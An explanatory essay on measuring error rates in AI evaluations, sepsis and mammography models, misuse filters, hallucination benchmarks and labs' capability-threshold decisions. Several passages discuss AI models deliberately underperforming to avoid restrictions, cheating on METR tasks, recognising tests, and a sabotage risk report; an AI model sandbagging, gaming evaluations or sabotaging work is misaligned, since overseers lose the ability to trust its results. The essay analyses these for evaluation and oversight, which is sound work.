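METR updated its measurements on November 20, 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities models need for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a week of work, and that the length of task models can complete (their time horizon) doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, the interval for Mythos Preview's horizon, from 8.5 to 55 hours,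 covers nearly ten months of progress.

The supply of tasks has to grow at a similar pace. Somebody must design each long task, make it gradable and, ideally, pay several experts to spend days on it. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not set an upper limit on the model's ability, and said it would need more hard tasks to do so by testing alone. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on its poor choices on a more open-ended task and partly on trends and information from Anthropic. Three months later, METR (2026) relied mainly on Anthropic's information to assess Mythos 5.1, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran only a few tests of its own.

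The November update adds tasks that take people far longer, along with open-ended ones that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Tasks that models still fail are valuable because they can set an upper limit on ability. But a task that every model fails carries as little information as one that every model solves. It can't show whether the next model is close to succeeding. When humans grade the answers, their disagreements add further error.

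### Choosing tasks near the line

Adaptive tests get more information from fewer items by matching each item's difficulty to the test taker's estimated ability, which the software updates after every answer. Fifty items that a model solves half the time carry as much information about its ability as 640 that it solves 98% of the time.

A tester who only needs to know whether a model is above or below a threshold can use only tasks near that threshold and stop once the answer is clear. Suppose the tester gives the model threshold-level tasks one at a time and stops when successes and failures differ by eight. For a model with a true success rate of 60%, this test gives the wrong result 3.8% of the time and takes 37 tasks on average. A fixed-length test would need about 65 tasks to keep that error to 5%. Model A, at 4%, would need only about nine tasks. A model exactly at the threshold would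 need 64 on average, and would be equally likely to be placed above or below it.

Adaptive testing needs a stock of tasks whose difficulty is already known. Exam boards estimate difficulty from the answers of thousands of students, while Nguyen and Fithian had answers from 26 AI systems. No selection method can pick 50-hour tasks from a suite whose longest tasks take about 30 hours. Adaptive testing reduces running costs when the suite is large, but METR has mainly lacked long tasks.

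### Errors that more tasks can't remove

A larger sample reduces chance error but not bias. One source of bias is a difference between the test tasks and the work a model will do. Unlike much real work, METR's tasks are self-contained and computers can grade them. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's chart, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, with those that OpenAI and Google report for their own internal work. The extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Some of that gap may come from the extrapolation, or from how the companies define a task and a success. But a difference anywhere near that size would matter far more than the width of METR's intervals.

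Weak elicitation causes the opposite error. A test may miss an ability because the testers gave the model poor tools, unclear instructions or too little time. Suppose a model could solve 60% of threshold-level tasks with good tools but solves 44% with the testers' tools. On 50 tasks it solves 22, and with a uniform prior the calculated chance that it is over the threshold is 20%, so the company correctly acts. On 5,000 tasks it solves 2,200, and the calculated chance is practically zero. The company wrongly does nothing, because the larger test gives a more precise estimate of the 44% rate but doesn't correct for the poor tools.

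METR tries to limit this error by first choosing the model's tools and fixing spurious failures on a small development set. After the main test, it checks whether the model had a large enough token budget. It also looks for runs in which the model cheated, which would inflate the score. These steps can find particular faults, but they can't rule out a better set-up.

A model might also underperform deliberately, for instance if it can tell that a high score would lead to restrictions. Adding more tasks of the same kind would not solve this, because the model could deliberately fail those too. In its evaluation of GPT-5, METR had an AI system review the model's written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says this review helped establish that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, and also revealed many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist about the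 model gave METR further confidence in the results. Both checks could still miss deliberate underperformance, since a model may not write down its reasons and a developer may not know about the problem.

The scores alone are weak evidence that a model failed deliberately. A model that hides a dangerous ability would do well on ordinary tasks and badly on threshold-level ones, but so would a model like A, which lacks the ability.

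## Error rates at the operating point in systems already in use

A capability test may have only 50 tasks near its threshold, but a classifier in daily use can make millions of decisions at one cut-off. Its operator can therefore measure its precision, the share of its flags that are correct. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, so a filter that did well on a test full of harmful messages may raise mostly false alarms in use if few real messages are harmful.

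### Rare harms among millions of messages

Suppose a company screens 10 million messages a day and 1,000 of them are harmful. A broad filter would catch 95% of the harmful messages and wrongly flag 1% of the harmless ones. A narrow filter would catch 60% and wrongly flag 0.01%.

| | Broad filter | Narrow filter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages caught | 950 | 600 |
| Harmful messages missed | 50 | 400 |
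| Harmless messages flagged | 99,990 | 1,000 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 37.5% |
| Accuracy on a test that is half harmful | 97% | 80% |
| Accuracy on a day's messages | 99.0% | 99.986% |

The broad filter is more accurate on the balanced test, but the narrow one is more accurate on real traffic. A filter that flagged nothing would be more accurate than either on real traffic, at 99.99%.

The broad filter catches 350 more harmful messages than the narrow one but raises 98,990 more false alarms, or about 283 for each extra catch. It is the better choice only if missing a harmful message is more than 283 times as bad as flagging a harmless one. That may be true if a flag only triggers another automatic check, but it is much less likely if a flag suspends someone's account. If people reviewed each flag for one minute, the broad filter would need about 210 full-time reviewers and the narrow one three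 or four.

When harm is this rare, precision depends almost entirely on the false positive rate. If the broad filter caught every harmful message, its precision would rise only from 0.94% to 0.99%. Halving its false positive rate would raise precision to 1.9%.

Small tests can't verify very low false-alarm rates. By the rule of three, showing that a filter wrongly flags at most 0.01% of harmless messages takes about 30,000 harmless messages without one false alarm. A filter with a true rate of 0.1% would raise 10,000 false alarms a day on 10 million harmless messages, yet it would have a 22% chance of raising none in a test of 1,500.

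### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 at three sites.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Its AUC was 0.63. With alerts at a score of 6 or more, the model flagged 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. It therefore caught 33% of cases, and 12% of the stays it flagged involved sepsis. Since about 7% of all stays involved sepsis, an alert less than doubled the chance that a patient had it.

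The alerts were even less useful than these rates suggest, because doctors had already recognised many of the cases. Only 183 of the patients whom the model caught had not received antibiotics promptly, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

The two sets of figures differ partly because Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently. One of the study's authors said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so this predictor can raise the AUC without giving the doctor new information.

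Later studies found that the model's performance varied widely. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) found an average AUC of 0.65 across 922,754 patients or stays, with chance explaining almost none of the variation between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reported that AUCs in external tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reported that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A hospital with many such patients could therefore expect worse performance than the average AUC suggested.

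A high AUC doesn't guarantee high precision either. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* (2016) tested a different alert in an emergency department over 15 months. Its AUC was 0.953, but at the cut-off in use, only 5.8% of alerts were correct. The alert caught 76.4% of severe sepsis cases and wrongly flagged 4.7% of other patients. Together, these figures imply that about 0.4% of patients had severe sepsis.

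A simple rule based on standard signs of inflammation had a precision of 17.2% in the same department, but caught only 21.6% of cases. Compared with the rule, the model raised about 21 more false alarms for each extra case it caught. Doctors might well accept that for a condition that can kill within days. The model's cut-off may therefore be well chosen despite a precision of 5.8%, but staff need to know that figure before they start responding to alerts.

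### The second version at four health systems

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past data. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had switched. The researchers made their comparison at the cut-off where the model caught 60% of cases at each site, which was not necessarily the cut-off that triggered alerts there.

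| Site | Sepsis base rate | AUC | Cut-off score | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 4% | 20% |

MetroHealth had the highest AUC and the lowest false positive rate, but its precision was lower than Oregon's because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. If sepsis had been as common at MetroHealth as at Oregon, about half of MetroHealth's flags would have been correct with the same error rates.

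The scores were not interchangeable between sites. A patient with a score of 30 would have been above the cut-off in Michigan and Oregon but below it at Emory and MetroHealth. A hospital that copied another's cut-off could have a very different detection rate, even after adjusting the model to its own data.

The 60% figure also excludes some patients. Epic's model can't give reliable scores in the first hour of care without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a result was available. At Michigan, these patients were 30% of all sepsis cases. If they count as misses, the model caught 42% of cases there. At the other three sites, the same correction lowers the figure to between 48% and 54%.

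Precision also depends on what counts as a correct flag. In the table, a flag is correct if the patient develops sepsis at any later point in the visit. By that standard, staff would have to check between four and eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. But a nurse responding to an alert may need to know whether the patient will develop sepsis soon. When the researchers judged each score separately and looked only four hours ahead, just one in every 24 to 69 scores above the cut-off was correct. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones would still be false.

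AUC ranked the two versions of the model correctly. The first version's AUC was between 0.65 and 0.84 across the four sites, and its precision at 60% detection was between 7% and 14%. The second version was better at every site and cut-off. A hospital could have relied on AUC to choose between the versions, but it would have needed local precision figures to decide how many staff to assign to the alerts.

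### A randomised trial of breast screening

The sepsis studies measured the errors of a model's scores, whereas a Swedish breast screening trial compared two complete ways of making the decision, one with AI and one without. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*.

The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 53,043 women to an AI screening procedure and 52,872 to the standard one. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI procedure, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could also see the scores.

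Screening programmes can count many of their misses by following women after a clear result and recording interval cancers, which are those diagnosed before the next scheduled screening. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 cancers against 93. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial showed, as it was designed to, that the AI procedure was not meaningfully worse.

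Screening caught 80.5% of known cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and both procedures correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported that among women with extremely dense breasts, whose cancers are harder to see, the detection rates were 71.1% with AI and 60% without. In interim results, the AI procedure cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

These rates imply that screening found about 340 cancers in the AI group and 260 in the standard group, with about 790 false alarms in each. Precision, the share of flags that were correct, was therefore about 30% with AI and 25% without. The false positive rates were equal, so the difference came from the additional cancers found in the AI group.

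Because participants were assigned at random, the two groups should have had nearly the same number of cancers. Including interval cancers, doctors diagnosed about 420 in the AI group and 355 in the standard group, a gap that is unlikely to be chance. The standard group therefore probably had dozens of cancers that doctors had yet to diagnose. If it had about 420, standard reading caught about 62% of them instead of 73.8%. Both groups may have had other undiagnosed cancers, in which case both procedures missed a larger share of cancers than the published rates suggest.

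Finding more cancers is not always a benefit. Screening with AI found about 80 more cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other additional cancers might have appeared at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. But Gommers and colleagues found fewer interval cancers with unfavourable characteristics in the AI group, which suggests that some of the earlier diagnoses mattered.

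The trial compared whole procedures, so its results include how radiologists reacted to the scores, which an AUC leaves out. But the trial tested only one cut-off, so it can't show whether sending examinations with a score of 9 to two radiologists would have caught enough extra cancers to justify the work.

### Misuse filters

AI companies use filters to stop their models from helping with serious crimes, such as making biological weapons. Published figures rarely include both the share of harmful requests a filter catches in real traffic and the share of harmless ones it blocks.

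Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports tests of filters on the inputs and outputs of a Claude model. The system blocked 14% of 10,000 artificially generated harmful prompts without the filters and more than 95% with them. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals were 0.38 percentage points higher with the filters, a difference of about 19 conversations that was not statistically significant. If that difference held across 10 million conversations a day, it would mean 38,000 more refusals daily.

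*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic for a later design. For 10 million conversations, that is 5,000 refusals. The refusal rate also limits precision, the share of refusals that are correct. If 1,000 of the 10 million conversations were harmful, at most 1,000 of the 5,000 refusals could be correct, a precision of 20%. The actual precision depends on how many conversations are harmful, which outsiders don't know.

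The later design screens everything with a filter that needs little compute, then checks whatever looks suspicious with one that needs more. Suppose the broad filter in the earlier example passes its 100,940 flagged messages to a second filter, which confirms 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones. The two filters together catch 855 harmful messages and wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless ones. The narrow filter alone raised the same number of false alarms but caught only 600 harmful messages.

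A second filter may do worse than this on harmless messages, because the only ones it receives are those the first filter wrongly flagged. If it also flagged 10% of them, there would be about 10,000 false flags a day and precision would fall from 46% to 8%. The company should therefore measure the second filter's error rates on messages the first has flagged, rather than on ordinary traffic.

### Answering and abstaining

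Language models also make threshold decisions when they either answer a question or abstain. Accuracy rewards guessing, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proves that when answers are marked only right or wrong, abstaining is never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Of the ten popular benchmarks it examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave partial credit.

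The paper proposes deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, so that answering is worthwhile only when the model's confidence is above *t*. Earlier versions of the SAT, a US college admissions test, also penalised wrong answers. The paper's main addition is telling the model the threshold. The model can then adjust to it, so one model may be best at every threshold. Testers can check whether a model adjusts properly by comparing its correct and incorrect answers at several thresholds.

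AA-Omniscience, a test from the independent firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often models guess. Its current version has 3,000 factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software. The firm defines the "hallucination rate" as wrong answers as a share of all the questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it answered partially or not at all.

| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate | Reported in 2026 |
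|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Max | 59% | November |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | Max | 55% | November |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Max | 50% | October |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | High | 11% | October |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | High | 4% | October |

The OpenAI figures are from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the others are from the firm's October results, including *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Each company defines its own settings, so "max" and "high" may not be equivalent.

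Astra's hallucination rate of 59% is the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't answer correctly, not among all questions. If a model answers 68% of all questions correctly, a rate of 59% means that it gets 19% wrong and answers the other 13% partially or not at all. The rate can rise even when a model improves. A model that gets 50% of questions correct and 10% wrong has a rate of 20%. If it learned enough to get 80% correct and still got 10% wrong, its rate would be 50%.

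Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists net scores of 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 48 for Claude Opus 5.5. Together with the hallucination rates, these scores imply that Carbon answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, while Opus answered about 65% correctly and 17% wrongly. Of the questions each model answered fully, Carbon got about 7% wrong and Opus about 21%.

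Which model is better therefore depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. The table shows what each model would score per 100 questions at different penalties, assuming its answers stayed the same.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 59 | 65 |
| 1 | 50% | 54 | 48 |
| 3 | 75% | 45 | 13 |
| 9 | 90% | 18 | −91 |

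Opus is ahead only when the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half a point. With a penalty of 9, a user would do much better to ignore Opus and score zero. Opus might abstain more often if its instructions stated the penalty, so these scores describe its behaviour on this test rather than the best it could do.

The model with the lowest hallucination rate isn't always the best choice either. Gemini 4 Argon's net score was outside the top three, so it was at most 46. Its hallucination rate was 4%, so it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly. Carbon would still be the better choice unless the penalty for a wrong answer were more than about four points.

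Hallucination rates have only a small effect on Artificial Analysis' overall ranking. Its Intelligence Index weights accuracy on this test at 10% and avoiding hallucinations at 5%, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. If GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate fell from 59% to 11%, its index score would rise by only 2.4 points, and a 24-point drop in accuracy would cancel the gain. Astra ranked second on the index in November despite its high hallucination rate.

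A model can guess less often without getting fewer answers right. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and found the newer model at least as accurate. Both figures come from an older version of the test. The firm has since removed questions that had become too easy, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% on the current version doesn't show that OpenAI's models are guessing more again.

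These are test results, and real users may ask easier questions. If a model could correctly answer 98% of what its users asked, a hallucination rate of 59% would produce wrong answers to about 1.2% of their questions, and a rate of 11% would produce wrong answers to about 0.2%. At 10 million questions a day, that would be 118,000 wrong answers a day at the higher rate and 22,000 at the lower.

### Errors that field data miss

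Operators can usually check their false alarms by reviewing flagged cases, but misses are much harder to find. In the example of 10 million messages, the broad filter misses 50 harmful messages and leaves almost 9.9 million others unflagged. Reviewers who picked unflagged messages at random would have to read about 200,000 to find one miss. Reading messages that scored just below the cut-off would find misses faster, but it would overlook harmful messages that scored far below it.

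If reviewers check only flagged cases, the operator can estimate the effect of a higher cut-off, because it would flag a subset of the same cases. The operator can't tell from this data what a lower cut-off would catch. An operator could therefore keep raising a filter's cut-off to reduce false alarms without seeing how many more harmful messages get through.

In medicine, the records can depend on what doctors noticed. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had taken a culture and given antibiotics. If nobody recognised or treated a patient's sepsis, they counted that patient as not having sepsis rather than as a missed case. The published detection rates may therefore be too high.

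Alerts can also change the outcomes used to judge them. A doctor who sees an alert may order the cultures and antibiotics that make the patient count as a sepsis case, which makes the alert look correct. Or prompt treatment may prevent the organ damage that the definition requires, so that a useful alert looks like a false alarm. The share of patients with sepsis did not change after the four sites introduced the new model, which is some evidence against a large effect, although the two biases could partly cancel out.

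Even complete error rates would not show whether a system does any good. A correct alert helps a patient only if it leads staff to act sooner than they otherwise would have. Wong and colleagues did not set out to measure deaths, so the second Epic model may predict sepsis much better than the first without saving more lives.

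## How AI companies decide that a model has crossed a capability threshold

A company judges whether a model has crossed a capability threshold only once or a few times, so it can't count its mistakes as the operator of a misuse filter can. It also can't check its judgment by trying to build a weapon. Companies describe their procedures in safety frameworks and report the tests and the outcome in a system card published with each major model. In several recent cases the test scores were inconclusive, and staff relied on a mixture of scores, surveys and expert opinion.

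### From a threat to a rating

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts with a threat model, which describes how a capable AI system could lead to severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It tracks a danger closely only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, impossible to cause in the same way without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas met these criteria in 2025: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement (using AI to speed up AI research).

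OpenAI then defines each capability threshold in words. In biology, a model reaches the "High" level if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention when connected to laboratory equipment. People who agree on what a model can do could still disagree about whether its help is "meaningful".

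Nobody can test these thresholds directly, so OpenAI uses proxy tests, which measure something safer that should go along with the dangerous ability. Each automated test has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have crossed the capability threshold. Testers run a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and with the best tools they have. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since somebody may later find a better way to use it.

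Some proxy tests are only distantly related to the threat. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which a model predicts whether each of 21 unpublished experiments will support a hypothesis. If a model predicted half of them correctly, the 95% margin of error would be about 21 percentage points. Another test measures how well a model invents new methods in computational biology, as a proxy for the creativity that might lead to unforeseen threats. OpenAI calls both tests exploratory. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists the tests behind a rating separately from "additional informational assessments".

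The results go to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of the company's leaders. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by experts to misuse the model. Under the framework, the group should use "holistic judgment", including about how sound the tests were. OpenAI's senior management can accept or reject the group's recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

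Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a High rating in biology or cybersecurity requires safeguards against misuse before release, and a Critical rating also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI had not yet specified those development safeguards, so a Critical rating would require it to halt further development until it had. OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that this does not meaningfully increase overall risk and OpenAI announces the change. The same test results could therefore lead to different safeguards depending on what a competitor has done.

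### Three frameworks compared

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework follow similar steps, but they use test scores differently.

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, May 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of the thresholds | High and Critical | Capability thresholds, linked to AI Safety Levels (ASLs) | Critical capability levels |
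| Lower threshold for biology | Meaningful help to novices in creating known threats | Significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds in making and using weapons | Help to actors with low to medium resources that adds to expected harm on a severe scale |
| Use of test scores | Indicative thresholds, which inform a committee's judgement | Evidence for ruling out a crossing | Alert thresholds, which give early warning of a crossing |

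Google DeepMind sets its alert thresholds below the critical level, so that a model should trigger an alert before it becomes dangerous. The gap they need depends on how fast models improve between tests. Suppose a critical level were a time horizon of 40 hours and the company tested every 3.6 months, the doubling time Faisal reported. The alert threshold would have to be 20 hours or less, even if the tests had no error.

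Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was below it. This default can matter more than the threshold's wording. If the evidence leaves a 20% chance of a crossing, a company that has to rule one out must add safeguards, while a company that acts only when a crossing is more likely than not will add none. Under the earlier ratio, where a missed crossing is 20 times as bad as a needless safeguard, adding safeguards is clearly the better choice.

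The frameworks have since changed. In the third version of its policy, from February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally and introduced regular risk reports, in which it makes a case for how much risk its models pose overall. In August 2026, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework after a model called Astra came close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI was still using its 2025 definition of that threshold.

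### What a saturated test can rule out

Most proxy tests are easier than causing the harm they stand for. A model that can't answer textbook questions about viruses is unlikely to guide a novice through making one, so a low score is good evidence that the model lacks the dangerous capability. A high score is much weaker evidence that the model has it, because making a weapon also takes materials, practical skill and many steps that the test leaves out.

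An invented example shows how this evidence weakens. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being over the threshold before testing, and 98% of models over the threshold would pass a certain test. While AI is weak, only 5% of models below the threshold pass it. If the model fails, the chance that it is over the threshold drops from 20% to 0.5%, and the company can safely rule out a crossing. If it passes, the chance rises to 83%.

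A few years later, the test has the same questions and pass mark, but 90% of the models below the threshold also pass. A pass now raises the chance that a model has crossed the threshold only from 20% to 21%. A fail lowers it to 4.8%, which is still about the point at which a company with the cost ratio above should act, so the test is almost useless whichever result it gives.

Harder tests can restore the evidence for a while. In November 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in its older set of cybersecurity tests but none of 13 in a newer set. The model triggered the alert for cyberattacks, but the company judged that it had not reached the critical level. But by the calculation behind the rule of three, 13 failures in 13 challenges are compatible with a success rate of up to about 21% on similar challenges.

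OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated July 9, rates the GPT-5.6 models High but not Critical for cyberattack capability. The two stronger models could find software vulnerabilities and parts of exploits, the programs that take advantage of them, but could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by themselves. This was fairly strong evidence that the models were below the Critical threshold, because they had failed at something close to what it describes. Within a month, OpenAI could no longer use this argument to rule out Critical cyberattack capability.

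On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, its next model. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments. After further work with public and private benchmarks, and with experts outside its automated tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Constantin reported that the new monitoring had a compute overhead of about 20%.

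### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its ASL-3 safeguards, which it had never used before. It said it had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it could no longer clearly rule that out, as it had for all its earlier models.

In one test described in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Experts then graded the plans. Anthropic's threat model implied that risk would be acceptable if access to Claude multiplied the average score by 2.8 or less, and significantly higher if it multiplied the score by 5 or more.

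| Group | Average score | Multiple of the internet-only score |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

Opus 4's multiple was 2.53, below the 2.8 limit for acceptable risk. A company that followed the number alone would have released the model without the new safeguards. But the number was very uncertain, mainly because its denominator, the internet-only average, was small and noisy. If the true average were 12% instead of 25%, the multiple would be 5.3, above the threshold for significant risk. If it were 38%, the multiple would be 1.7.

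The same uncertainty applied to Sonnet 4. With an internet-only average of 12%, its multiple would be 3.5. Anthropic nevertheless ruled out that Sonnet 4 had crossed the threshold and released it with the weaker ASL-2 safeguards. The trial alone could not have justified treating the two models differently, but the company also had results from other tests, on which Sonnet was generally the weaker model, so the decision may well have been right.

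Adding safeguards that Opus 4 didn't need would also have had fairly minor drawbacks. The new filters targeted a narrow range of requests about weapons, and most users would never encounter them. The other main safeguard was stronger security against theft of the model, which Anthropic would have needed soon anyway. When an unneeded safeguard has such minor drawbacks, a company can reasonably adopt it even if there is only a small chance that the model has crossed the threshold.

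### Anthropic's releases in 2026

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, one of its thresholds for AI research was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic wrote in the system card that the model had saturated most of the company's automated tests in this area, so they no longer helped rule out that the model had crossed the threshold.

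Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. None believed the company could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for such a researcher within three months. Their estimates of how much the model increased their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

Staff who use a model every day notice weaknesses that benchmarks miss, such as trouble managing a vague project for a week. But the sixteen answers are not independent, because the respondents used the same model at the same company and had probably discussed it with each other. A positive answer would also burden their employer. People can misjudge how much AI helps them, too. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers thought that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had made them 19% slower. Those tools are long out of date, but the trial is still a reason for caution about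 self-reports.

Trials that measure what people do with AI models can be imprecise, and their results can be out of date by the time they are published. The research organisation Active Site had 153 novices spend eight weeks on laboratory tasks related to making a virus. About 5.2% of those with access to AI models completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. That is four or five people in each group, so the AI could plausibly have doubled or halved the success rate. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, and stronger ones were available by the time the results came out in February 2026. Anthropic cited this kind of delay as one reason its evidence on biological risk remained ambiguous.

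In the Opus 4 trial, people with an AI model wrote much better plans, but in another trial, a different group with AI models did not clearly do better at laboratory work. Both trials are only proxies for the capability threshold, and a company that trusts the planning test will see more danger than one that trusts the laboratory trial.

Anthropic also published a report in February on the risk that Opus 4.6 would itself carry out sabotage. METR reviewed the report and agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from such actions was very low but not negligible. It disagreed with parts of the argument and warned that the model's ability to recognise tests might have weakened some of the evidence. METR's confidence came partly from the weeks in which people had used the model without a major incident, which is useful evidence that a company can get only after release.

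### GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol

On November 17, 2026 OpenAI released two models with different ratings. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) summarises them:

| Area | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Critical | Critical |
| Biological and chemical | High | High |
| AI self-improvement | High | Below High |

In the 2025 framework, a model is High for self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. This threshold describes an effect on a whole organisation, but OpenAI tests models on separate tasks. For GPT-5.2, in December 2025, it used four: reproducing code changes made by its own staff, competing in machine learning contests (MLE-Bench), replicating research papers (PaperBench), and answering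 questions about problems that had delayed its projects (OPQA). A model could do well on all four and still be a poor assistant, for example if researchers had to spend hours checking its work.

Measures of AI use inside the company relate more directly to the threshold, but they can also mislead. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. By its own metrics, the company had also reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. An intern is less capable than a mid-career engineer, so reaching that goal doesn't contradict the lower rating of the models OpenAI had released by then. But the 3.1 figure measures effort, so a day that an agent spends on a failed experiment counts as much as one that produces a discovery.

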